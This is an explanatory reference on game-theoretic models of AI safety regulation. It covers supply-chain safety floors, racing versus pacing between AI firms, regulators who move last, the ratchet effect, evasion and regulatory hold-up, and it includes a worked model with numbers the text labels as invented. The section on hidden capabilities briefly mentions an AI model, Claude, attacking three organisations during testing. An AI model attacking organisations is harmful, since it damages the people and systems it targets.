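Floors on both companies double the level of safety and leave both companies richer than they would be without regulation. Without regulation, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. If each agreed to add 0.5 to safety, each would earn 0.25. But once the generalist had done its part, the specialist could earn 0.31 by adding only 0.25. The generalist foresees this and never makes the deal. The two floors make the deal enforceable. Laufer and colleagues show that for any split of the revenue, setting both floors slightly above the unregulated levels makes both companies better off.

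They suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies openly ask for regulation. This is plausible, but a company might also want rules that burden its competitors, and the model can't represent that motive because it has no competing generalist.

Laufer and colleagues also let customers pay for performance as well as safety, and solved nearly 50,000 versions of that game by computer. Safety floors again backfired when they were set slightly below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the specialist. The floors that helped both companies applied about equally to each. In an example with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets, and adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist prevented this.

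### Why another supply-chain model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a similar chain and finds that weak floors do no harm. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates an access fee, chooses how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the businesses money. The provider doesn't bear these costs directly, but it earns a higher fee for a safer model.

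Safety training consists of collecting examples, and accidents become rarer as the number of examples grows. The provider's examples are less relevant to a business than its own, so n examples from the provider count for only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A business that adds k examples has an effective total of k + n^ρ. It adds examples until one more would cost as much as the accidents it would prevent. Each business therefore has a target total and collects enough examples to make up the difference between n^ρ and that target.

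Suppose each business wants the equivalent of 100 examples and the provider supplies 30. Each business then adds the other 70.

- A floor of 80 on the finished product changes nothing, because the businesses already want 100.
- A floor of 120 makes each business add 90. In Tsoy's model the provider never cuts its own work in response to such a floor. In some cases it does more, because its examples now save the businesses more and it can charge for part of the saving.
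- A floor that forces the provider to supply 50 leads each business to add 50 instead of 70, and the total stays at 100. This kind of floor raises the total only if the provider alone must supply more than 100.

A minimum safety standard for the finished product therefore raises safety as soon as it requires more than companies would otherwise provide, while a standard for the model provider may only change who pays for safety. New York's and Illinois's new laws apply mostly to the companies that train large models, although they do not set a measured level of safety.

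Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to the lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that downstream companies respond differently when the provider does less safety work. Laufer and colleagues' specialist normally adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so a cut by the generalist makes the product less safe unless a floor forces the specialist to compensate. Tsoy's businesses compensate even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to shift work onto them. Which model fits a real supply chain depends on whether companies do more safety work when the AI model they buy is less safe, and neither paper has data on this.

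In Tsoy's model, competition leads each business to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. In the race models, by contrast, competition reduces safety. Very strong competition can reduce total safety investment in Tsoy's model too, by cutting the profits that fund it, and the provider may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit.

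Both papers warn that strict floors can stop development. In the example based on Laufer and colleagues' formulas, no product reaches the market if the floor on the specialist is above 2. In both models, companies can also profit from safety. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the government enforces its floors perfectly. The results reveal little about harm to people outside the market, the harm that worried Askell and colleagues.

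### Two firms that watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far two such firms would go without an agreement or a regulator.

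Each firm watches the other throughout, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each advances its technology at the same constant speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and the more advanced technology determines the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time). Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from their technology.

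A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage rate at which continuing would raise its future profits with the hazard rate, which is the rate at which it risks losing all of them. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find lower and upper limits on how far the technology advances.

The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advances. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the percentage gain from continuing never falls when the rival is more advanced. The last active firm therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist, so it won't stop earlier.

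The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always wrongly believed that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it keeps expecting to pull ahead. When even this firm thinks that continuing isn't worth the danger, no rational firm continues. The proof uses backward induction:

1. Suppose firm B has already stopped when firm A reaches the upper limit. A's rival really is frozen, so A's best choice is to stop immediately.
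2. Suppose both are still active at the limit. If B stops, A sees it at once and stops too, for the reason just given. B can therefore end the race by stopping.
3. If B continues instead, it can do no better than it would against a rival frozen at the limit. But even against such a rival, continuing is worse than stopping. B therefore stops, and so does A.

In one of the paper's examples, each unit of technology expands the market, adding 0.3 to a firm's rate of profit growth, and a firm level with its rival gains another 0.5 by winning customers from it. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, reaching 0.8, the sum of these two gains, at a technology level of about 3.5, which is the upper limit. A monopolist would stop at about 1.9. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would choose about 1.0, because customers won from each other add nothing to their joint profit.

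Firms that look ahead do stop racing in this model, but later than both would like. Each stops only because it expects its rival to follow. If it assumed its rival would keep racing regardless, it would never stop, since stopping alone would reduce its profit without ending the danger.

The upper limit assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a firm could resume, threats to do so might keep the race going beyond the limit or help both firms stop much earlier. The limit also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If the technology stayed dangerous after both firms had stopped, the growth of the hazard would matter instead of its level. More background danger could then prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose.

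### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues. In an example with constant risk, each year of development raises a firm's own profit by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%. (The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so years are used for convenience.) The disaster hazard is 100% a year while either firm is active, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. With prompt news, both firms would stop at once. If news takes more than 15 years on average, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium as well. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so both may hold out for a while. The wait shrinks as news gets faster.

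Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops, even after seeing the other firm stop. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give the following payoffs, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

| What the firm does | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
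| No agreed date: stops first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| No agreed date: keeps racing | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Agreed date: stops on it | 10 | 0.74 |
| Agreed date: waits for news that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

When there is no agreed date for stopping, a rational rival waits for news, and a developer does better by stopping first if the rival is more than about 17% likely to be rational. When both expect a stop on a known date, a developer does better by keeping to it if that chance is above about 9%. Below about 9%, then, stopping is not worthwhile in either case. Between about 9% and 17%, it is worthwhile only with a known date, and above about 17% it is worthwhile with or without one.

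- Below 9%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and a disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody stops. Neither firm is willing to go first, so the outcome depends on whether they expect to stop together.
- Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the probability is at most about 4%.

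These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous, and they aren't estimates for real companies.

In this model, a government that improved monitoring a little could make matters worse, although improving it a lot would help. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%. If news takes three years to arrive on average, rational firms can still stop on a known date. If it takes one year, they cannot, because a firm now loses little by waiting for proof, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months.

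A rival that lacks foresight does less harm here than a stubborn one. A firm that reacted sensibly to its competitor's moves without predicting them would race while the competitor raced and stop after learning that the competitor had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's rational rival does the same while waiting for news, so stopping first could still be worthwhile against a firm that only reacts.

### Racing and pacing

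In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing development so that safety research could catch up. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether profit-seeking firms might do this without government intervention. Unlike in the earlier paper, firms can slow down, pause and resume, and technology that is too advanced stays dangerous during a pause.

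Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe sets a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, the hazard stays constant or rises as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at a rate α per unit of its own capability, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by β, which is smaller than α.

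Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, if both firms are at the safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe, they advance at speed g, which keeps them there. If they are level but somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

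Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, firms discount the future at rate r, and both start at the threshold. Per unit of current profit, the two plans are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below this level, racing is the better plan for both firms, and either would abandon permanent pacing.

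The hazard must be higher for a leader to gain from slowing down alone than from slowing down together with its rival, because in a joint slowdown each firm also avoids the damage that the other's progress would have done. If its rival always races, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ for a while, so it gains if λ > (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two thresholds divide the possible hazards into three regions. They first consider strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Between racing and permanent pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. If the hazard rises with distance, they replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

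In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if the other will race regardless. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. It therefore keeps racing, but it would slow down if it expected the rival to join it in pacing afterwards.

Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds because firms then give up less by pacing. Patient firms are also more inclined to pace. But if AI is already far ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much, and both firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

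Firms might also take past conduct into account. In a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace as long as neither has ever raced, and both race forever once either does. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper threshold, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both firms prefer it to racing. When the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only outcome, even if strategies can depend on the whole history.

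### Hidden capabilities

A firm can also develop a model internally and release it later. If every model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag, a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it when the rival starts racing too. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with a constant hazard and the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which they use in an example.

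| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium if progress is visible | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing | None |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Either | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing | No limit |

In the middle region, firms can pace only if the lag is short enough, and the lower the hazard, the shorter it must be. At a high hazard, firms can pace regardless of the lag. For this part, Fudenberg and Koh use Nash equilibrium, a weaker requirement, under which joint racing also remains possible at every hazard. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems.

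This case for transparency is simpler than the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where somewhat faster news could prevent a joint stop, because firms in the later paper never doubt each other's rationality. The formulas also assume that a model does no harm before its release. But Claude's attacks on three organisations took place during testing, so a hidden race could be dangerous well before rivals learned of it.

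### Does the other side make up for a cut, or copy it?

The effect of foresight in these models depends largely on how a developer expects others to respond. Laufer and colleagues' generalist expects the specialist to make up for missing safety work, so it does less. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a firm may slow down because it expects its competitor to do the same. Even then, it slows down only if the danger is great enough, the news travels in time and it trusts the competitor to respond. A firm with too little trust expects its restraint to be wasted.

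No regulator in these papers responds to what developers do. Laufer and colleagues, like Tsoy, fix the floors before anyone invests, so a generalist can exploit a weak floor without worrying that the government will raise it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no government, and only a competitor can punish a firm that deviates. None of the four models can therefore show what developers would do if they expected rules to respond to their choices. That would require a regulator that acts after developers invest, so that developers have to predict its response as well as each other's.

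## What changes when the regulator moves last and developers know it?

A regulator that moves last chooses the best rule for the systems developers have already built. This can leave society worse off than a rule settled in advance. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even when the government shares society's goals and knows exactly how its policies work.

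One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people do build, protecting the houses with dams and levees is better than letting them flood. The government can announce that it will never build levees, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both.

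Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Few people would propose this, because inventors would expect it and stop inventing. Governments instead set the length of patent protection in advance.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice after others have acted on it. It affects many policy decisions, according to the background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004). It can arise even when a late-moving government correctly weighs all the future effects of its policy. The government ignores only the effect that expecting the policy had on earlier decisions, because by then nobody can change those decisions. Moving late therefore does no harm if the expected policy never influenced anyone. Commitment matters only if some developers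 look ahead, since naive ones would do the same thing whether or not the regulator had bound itself. Developers needn't look ahead perfectly, because Kydland and Prescott require only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to conditions.

In an AI race, a regulator might threaten a very strict safety standard to make developers careful. If they build carelessly anyway, meeting that standard would require expensive changes to finished systems, so the regulator may then prefer a weaker standard. The threat against a lone racer in the earlier two-developer game was empty for a similar reason.

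Literature searches found no AI race paper that compares rivals who anticipate regulation with rivals who don't, under the same late-moving regulator. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists open questions for models of AI development, including the choice of regulatory arrangements and the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives.

### A floor that follows the industry

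The following model is this reference's own. It comes from no published paper, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

There are N developers. Each chooses its safety investment, s, before any rule exists, to maximise

g·s − c·s²/2 − q·r·(m − s)²/2.

The first term is the developer's private benefit from safety, such as fewer accidents and more trusting customers. The second is the cost of the work, which rises faster as s increases. The third is the expected cost of regulation. With probability q, the regulator later sets a safety floor, m, and every developer must raise its system to that level. The number r measures how expensive these upgrades are.

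The regulator sees what everyone has built before it chooses m. Each unit of safety at each developer is worth D to the public, and the regulator weighs this against the cost of upgrades. Raising the floor by a little more brings D per developer and costs r times the average gap between the floor and existing safety. The two are equal when

m = average safety + D/r.

Suppose g = 2, c = 1, q = 0.5, D = 2, r = 1 and N = 2. The regulator's best late floor is then always 2 units above the average. A developer's choice now depends on how much of this it foresees.

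- **A naive developer** ignores the third term. It adds safety until the private benefit of another unit, g, equals the cost, c·s. It therefore chooses s = g/c = 2.
- **A developer with fixed-rule anticipation** expects the floor but treats it as given. Another unit of safety also reduces the expected upgrade cost, by q·r·(m − s). If all developers think this way, they choose the same s and the gap m − s is D/r, so the saving is q·D. Each chooses s = (g + qD)/c = 3.
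- **A developer with responsive-rule anticipation** knows that its own safety raises the average by 1/N and that the floor rises with it. Another unit of safety therefore closes only 1 − 1/N of a unit of the gap. If all developers think this way, each chooses s = (g + qD(1 − 1/N))/c = 2.5.

| Both developers are | Safety investment | Floor, if the regulator acts | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
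| Naive | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Responsive-rule | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.875 |
| Fixed-rule | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of anticipation raise safety investment here, but developers that understand the regulator better invest less than those that take the floor as given. None of the three formulas includes the upgrade cost r. When upgrades are more expensive, closing each unit of the gap costs developers more, but the regulator requires them to close a smaller gap, and the two effects cancel. Developers still earn more when r is high, which gives them a reason to make late compliance difficult (the idea behind regulatory hold-up).

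### Why rivalry weakens the ratchet

The difference between 3 and 2.5 is due to the ratchet effect, in which good performance today leads the regulator to demand more tomorrow. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) traces the formal argument to a 1985 paper by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole. The classic case is a factory in a planned economy that produces less than it could so that the planners won't raise its quota. It would have no reason to hold back if the planners could commit to leaving the quota alone.

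A monopolist faces the full ratchet effect because its own safety is the industry average, so the floor is always 2 units above whatever it has built. If it invests 2, it must later upgrade to 4, and if it invests 3, it must upgrade to 5. Both upgrades cost the same, so extra safety does not reduce the later cost of compliance, and the monopolist chooses 2, just as a naive firm would.

A developer with rivals controls only part of the average. With two developers, each extra unit of safety raises the floor by half a unit, so the developer gets half a unit closer to it. With five, the floor rises by a fifth of a unit. Safety investment by developers who anticipate a responsive rule therefore rises from 2 for a monopolist to 2.5 with two developers, 2.8 with five and 2.9 with ten. As the number of developers grows, each has less effect on the rule, and investment approaches 3, the level under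 a fixed rule.

Competition usually reduces safety in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Han and colleagues. It increases safety in this model because developers don't race for speed and compete only to be less exposed to the coming rule. When all developers are alike, none gains an advantage, because each invests more to get closer to the floor and together they raise it. They would earn more if they all agreed to invest 2, so this regulator should worry about developers coordinating their safety levels.

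### What a binding promise would add

Suppose the regulator could promise a floor of 5 regardless of what the developers build. Each developer would then invest 3. Compared with the outcome at 2.5, each developer would earn 0.375 less profit and the public would gain 1 per developer.

If both developers invest 3, the regulator would choose a floor of 5 afterwards even if it hadn't promised to. The promise matters only if a developer invests less. If one developer cuts its investment to 2.56, the average falls and the regulator would prefer a floor of 4.78. Without a commitment to 5, a developer that foresees this gains by making the cut. Its rival has the same incentive, so both end up investing 2.5.

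Regulators' promises are usually only partly binding, so Fiocco and Guo (2020), in *Regulatory risk, vertical integration, and upstream investment*, treat commitment as a probability. In their model, a regulator announces a policy for a firm that supplies an essential input, such as network access. The regulator keeps to the policy with some probability and otherwise revises it after the firm has invested.

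The same device works in the model above. Suppose that a regulator that acts is equally likely to keep its promise of 5 or to set the best late floor instead. Developers then invest 2.8, so a half-credible promise achieves 60% of the gain from a binding one. More credibility always raises safety investment in this model, but Fiocco and Guo describe a case in which some doubt about the regulator is useful because it can encourage the supplier to merge with a customer. The merged firm needs less payment to invest because it shares in the customer's benefit.

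### One naive rival

The comparison so far changed both developers at once. To isolate the effect of the rival's foresight, keep one developer at responsive-rule anticipation and change only the other. With the same numbers, the first developer's best choice is

s = (20 + rival's safety investment)/9.

A developer that expects regulation invests 2.5 in safety against a rival that also expects it, but 22/9, or about 2.44, against a naive rival, which invests 2. Because the naive rival invests less, the regulator will set a lower floor, and the developer has slightly less reason to prepare for it.

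The next table covers every pairing, assuming that each anticipating developer correctly predicts what its rival will do.

| Developer's own type | Against a naive rival | Against a responsive-rule rival | Against a fixed-rule rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Responsive-rule | 2.44 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Fixed-rule | 2.8 | 2.91 | 3 |

A developer's safety investment depends much more on its own foresight than on its rival's. Replacing a responsive-rule rival with a naive one lowers the first developer's investment by only 0.06, from 2.5 to 2.44. The industry average falls further, from 2.5 to 2.22, almost entirely because the naive rival itself invests less. A modeller can therefore predict one developer's conduct fairly well despite a wrong assumption about its rival, but needs the right assumption to predict the safety of the whole industry. A developer that mistakes a naive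 rival for one like itself, and so invests 2.5 instead of 2.44, loses less than 0.002 in expected profit.

Each developer earns more by anticipating the responsive rule, whatever its rival does, but both earn less when both anticipate it than when neither does. A developer that anticipates the rule earns 1.11 against a naive rival, which earns only 0.77 because its competitor's extra safety raises the floor for both. Two naive developers earn 1 each, while two that anticipate the rule earn 0.875 each. The public gains from the additional safety.

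### The assumptions behind these numbers

Some of the results would change considerably under other assumptions.

The first is that the floor rises one for one with average safety, which follows from supposing that every unit of safety is equally valuable to the public. If further safety were worth less once systems were fairly safe, the floor would rise more slowly and the ratchet would be weaker. A regulator that aimed for a fixed level of safety, regardless of what the industry had achieved, would remove the ratchet. One that based the floor on the safest developer's practice would strengthen the ratchet for that developer, putting it in the same position as a monopolist.

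The rival has little influence on the first developer partly because the model leaves out the race for speed, so a rival matters only through the floor. In a real race, a naive rival that skimps on safety may also build faster and take customers. A careful developer could then lose much more than in the model and, depending on the race, might respond by sharply cutting its own safety investment.

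In the model, the probability of regulation, q, does not depend on what developers do. If visible carelessness made a rule more likely, developers would have another reason to be safe. They might also have a reason to be careless, if the regulator would drop a rule that few developers could meet. The model has only one period before the rule arrives, so it excludes front-loading, in which developers hurry to do what the rule will restrict.

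Finally, the cost of upgrading rises with the square of the gap, and early safety work counts fully towards the later floor. Developers would prepare less if they didn't know what kind of safety the regulator would require. A company might spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks, for example, and then face a rule about biological weapons.

### Evidence from European telecoms

The model's regulator demands more when firms invest more. Grajek and Röller found that regulators behaved similarly in European telecommunications, using data on more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. During this period, governments made the incumbents, which were former monopolies, rent parts of their networks to new competitors at regulated prices. This helped competitors enter the market but reduced what an incumbent could earn from improving its network.

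Grajek and Röller measured regulation in each country and year by an index of five requirements, such as giving competitors full control of the line to a customer's home. They measured investment by changes in the value of operators' physical assets. Regulation affects investment, but investment may also affect regulation, so they estimated the two effects together, using factors such as regulation in similar countries and the government's political position to help separate them.

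Incumbents that invested more faced stricter rules. The estimates imply that doubling an incumbent's infrastructure raised the regulation index by about 0.11 in the short run, and the index ranged from 0.14 to 0.86 in the sample. Investment by the new competitors had no detectable effect on regulation. Stricter rules also reduced incumbents' investment. Raising the index by 0.5, roughly the change in the older member states between 1997 and 2002, lowered incumbents' infrastructure by about 47% in the long run, even after accounting for how competitors' investment encouraged their own. Grajek and Röller conclude that regulators had a commitment problem.

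The first estimate supports the assumption that rules respond to firms' investment. The evidence that firms held back because they foresaw this response is weaker, since the study has no separate measure of their expectations. The study also assumes that regulators and operators choose at the same time, while the model's regulator moves last. Deutsche Telekom, one of the incumbents, provided funding, and the statistical method for isolating incumbents' investment was fairly weak. Access rules also differ from safety rules because they let competitors use an incumbent's investment, whereas a safety floor only requires firms to invest more.

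The contrast between incumbents and new competitors suggests changing the model so that the regulator weights each developer by its size. If one of two developers under the responsive rule accounts for 80% of the industry, it invests 2.21 and the smaller one invests 2.66. The large developer's investment largely determines its own floor, so it behaves almost like a monopolist. If AI regulators watch the leading laboratories most closely, the ratchet would discourage safety investment most there.

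### Evasion and escalation

A late-moving regulator may also respond to bad conduct. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe a game between governments and technology companies with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate what companies do within its borders.
2. Companies comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the country.
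3. The government tolerates the evasion or escalates, for example by extending its law to activities abroad.

Google Books is an example of evasion. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the service in Europe. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of escalation. A court had ruled that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in foreign data centres, and Congress responded by requiring American companies to provide such data wherever they keep it.

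A company that considers only the first step may evade a rule that a more far-sighted company would obey. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that complying costs 5 and moving abroad costs 2. If the government extends its law, a company that moved must pay the 5 as well, so moving is worthwhile only if the chance of the government extending its law is below 60%. Lancieri and colleagues note that evasion is relatively rare even among digital companies, which could move fairly cheaply, and attribute this partly to companies' awareness of what governments can do next.

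Companies in this game behave better when they expect the government to respond. In the worked model, developers who expect a response invest less in safety than they would if they took the floor as given. The results differ because a company facing escalation can avoid it by complying, while a developer facing a ratchet brings on a higher floor by doing well on safety. A real AI regulator could do both, punishing evasion while raising the standard for everyone as safety practices improve.

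Lancieri and colleagues offer a verbal framework with no equations, so it can't predict how much a company would spend on safety. Their framework also lets companies influence the rules directly. They report that in 2024, technology companies cited an innovation race when they pressed California's governor to veto an AI safety bill. A developer with such influence might foresee a rule and invest in preventing it instead of preparing for it. Moving abroad may also be less useful against the EU's AI Act, which applies across borders from the start.

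### A tax and a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator that sets its policy before development begins. A single developer works on a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and learns more as it goes. The regulator can't see what the developer learns and doesn't know how much there is to learn. The developer wants to take development at least as far as the regulator would like, for instance because others bear part of the harm.

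Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives the regulator the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn. That policy combines a fixed tax for taking part with a hard quota on how far development may go. Suppose that, on present knowledge, development to level l is worth 4l − l²/2 to the developer and costs the public l²/2. The developer would stop at 4 if left alone. The quota is 2, where the combined value is highest. The tax is 6, which is all the developer expects to gain from reaching level 2. These numbers are invented, but the formulas for the tax and quota are theirs.

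The tax doesn't increase with the amount of development, so below the quota the developer can react to what it learns. If bad news makes it want to stop early, the regulator, which is more cautious, would want to stop as well. But good news may make the developer optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would still prefer to stop. The quota guards against this. Without a quota, a policy such as a tax that rises steadily with development can produce arbitrarily bad results in the worst case.

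The regulator must commit to this policy, as in the flood-plain example. When the developer reaches the quota, its news may be so good that both sides would gain from going further. But the regulator can't tell very good news from mildly good news, and a developer with either would ask for a higher quota. If the regulator regularly agreed, the quota would no longer protect the public. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator that learns for itself can move the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs about the danger.

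A similar principle would help in the worked model. If the floor depended on the regulator's own evidence about the danger rather than on average safety, a developer could invest more without raising the standard it would later have to meet. In practice the two are hard to separate, because regulators learn much of what they know from developers. The European Commission, for example, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents.

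Koh and Sanguanmoo's results don't show how a quota would affect a race. Their model has only one developer, and the quota limits how far it may take the technology. The model doesn't include how much the developer spends on safety. Several developers under the same quota might still compete to reach it first, and we can't tell from the model how carefully they would work.

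## When does expecting regulation lower safety investment?

In the worked model of a late-moving regulator, developers that expected a rule invested more in safety than naive ones. This result depends on assuming that developers cannot affect whether the rule comes and lose nothing by being slower than a rival. Without those assumptions, expecting a rule can make developers less careful. They may refuse to prepare so that the regulator finds the rule too burdensome to impose, which economists call regulatory hold-up. They may also hurry to do whatever the rule will restrict, which is called front-loading.

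### Refusing to prepare

Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. Gersbach and Glazer point out in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that a firm expecting such a rule may decline to invest, hoping to force the regulator to drop the rule.

A small game, again with invented numbers, shows when this works. Each of two developers can prepare for a safety rule by investing 2 now, perhaps in the records and test tools an outside auditor would need. If the regulator adopts the rule, a developer that has not prepared must pay 5. The rule is worth 8 to the public, and the regulator decides whether to adopt it after seeing who has invested. If neither developer has invested, compliance would cost them 10 in total, so the regulator drops the rule. If at least one has invested, the remaining cost is at most 5, and the regulator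 adopts it.

| Cost to a developer | If its rival invests | If its rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| It invests | 2 | 2 |
| It does not invest | 5 | 0 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice, so there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. The developers prefer the second, which costs them nothing, but the public then loses a rule worth twice what preparing for it would have cost. A developer certain that the rule was coming would only need to compare 2 with 5, and would invest.

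A developer that is unsure whether its rival will invest in safety should do so itself if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to invest. The regulator here is perfectly predictable, so the developer is uncertain only about its rival, though it might well describe this as uncertainty about regulation.

The rival's foresight matters far more in this game than in the worked model. A naive rival never invests, because it sees no benefit in preparing. A developer with responsive-rule anticipation then doesn't invest either, and the rule is never introduced. If the rival has fixed-rule anticipation, it always invests, and the same developer has to invest too, which prevents the hold-up.

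### Why a tax can fail where permits succeed

Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) sets out a version with two firms. Each firm first decides whether to build a clean plant. The government then sets the tax that is best for society given the plants that exist, and finally the firms choose how much to produce.

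Suppose the price equals 1 minus total output and production itself is free. Each unit from a dirty plant causes 0.2 in harm, and a clean plant costs 0.06. Breitscheidel and Gersbach's formulas then give these results, with profits shown after subtracting the cost of the plant.

| Firms with clean plants | Tax per unit of dirty output | Clean firm earns | Dirty firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | – | 0.111 |
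| One | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Both | – | 0.051 | – |

Society does best if both firms invest. But if neither has, a firm that invests alone lowers its profit from 0.111 to 0.100, so both may stay dirty. The government doesn't tax two dirty firms because, with little competition, they already produce less than is best for society, and a tax on both would reduce output further. A tax on a single dirty firm does less damage, since the clean firm takes over some of its sales. If the government could commit to a tax of 0.2 in every case, two dirty firms would earn only 0.071 each. Either would then gain by investing, and both would end up clean.

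Tradeable permits can remove the advantage of holding out. Suppose that in the two-developer game, a developer that prepares early receives a spare permit, which it can sell to an unprepared rival for 3. A developer that invests alone then spends 2 and receives 3, for a net gain of 1. Its rival pays 3 for the permit instead of 5 for late compliance, but investing would have cost it only 2. Each developer therefore invests whatever the other does, and neither needs to buy a permit. Gersbach and Glazer also find an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government imposes the rule, even though no permits are traded. They add that a lack of trade may indicate that firms have cut pollution a great deal.

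A government can get a similar result by taxing firms that don't comply and paying the money to those that do, as Gersbach (2002) proposed in *How to get firms to invest*. Breitscheidel and Gersbach find that when firms compete by choosing quantities and harm is proportional to emissions, announcing the subsidy rate leads both firms to invest. But when they compete on price, announcing the subsidy rate doesn't work, and announcing the tax rate leads only one firm to invest.

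Both remedies would be difficult to apply to AI. A regulator can measure pollution in tonnes and let one plant's cut offset another's emissions, but it has no comparable unit for AI safety. And if a careless developer bought a permit from a careful one, the careless developer's system would be no less likely to cause a catastrophe.

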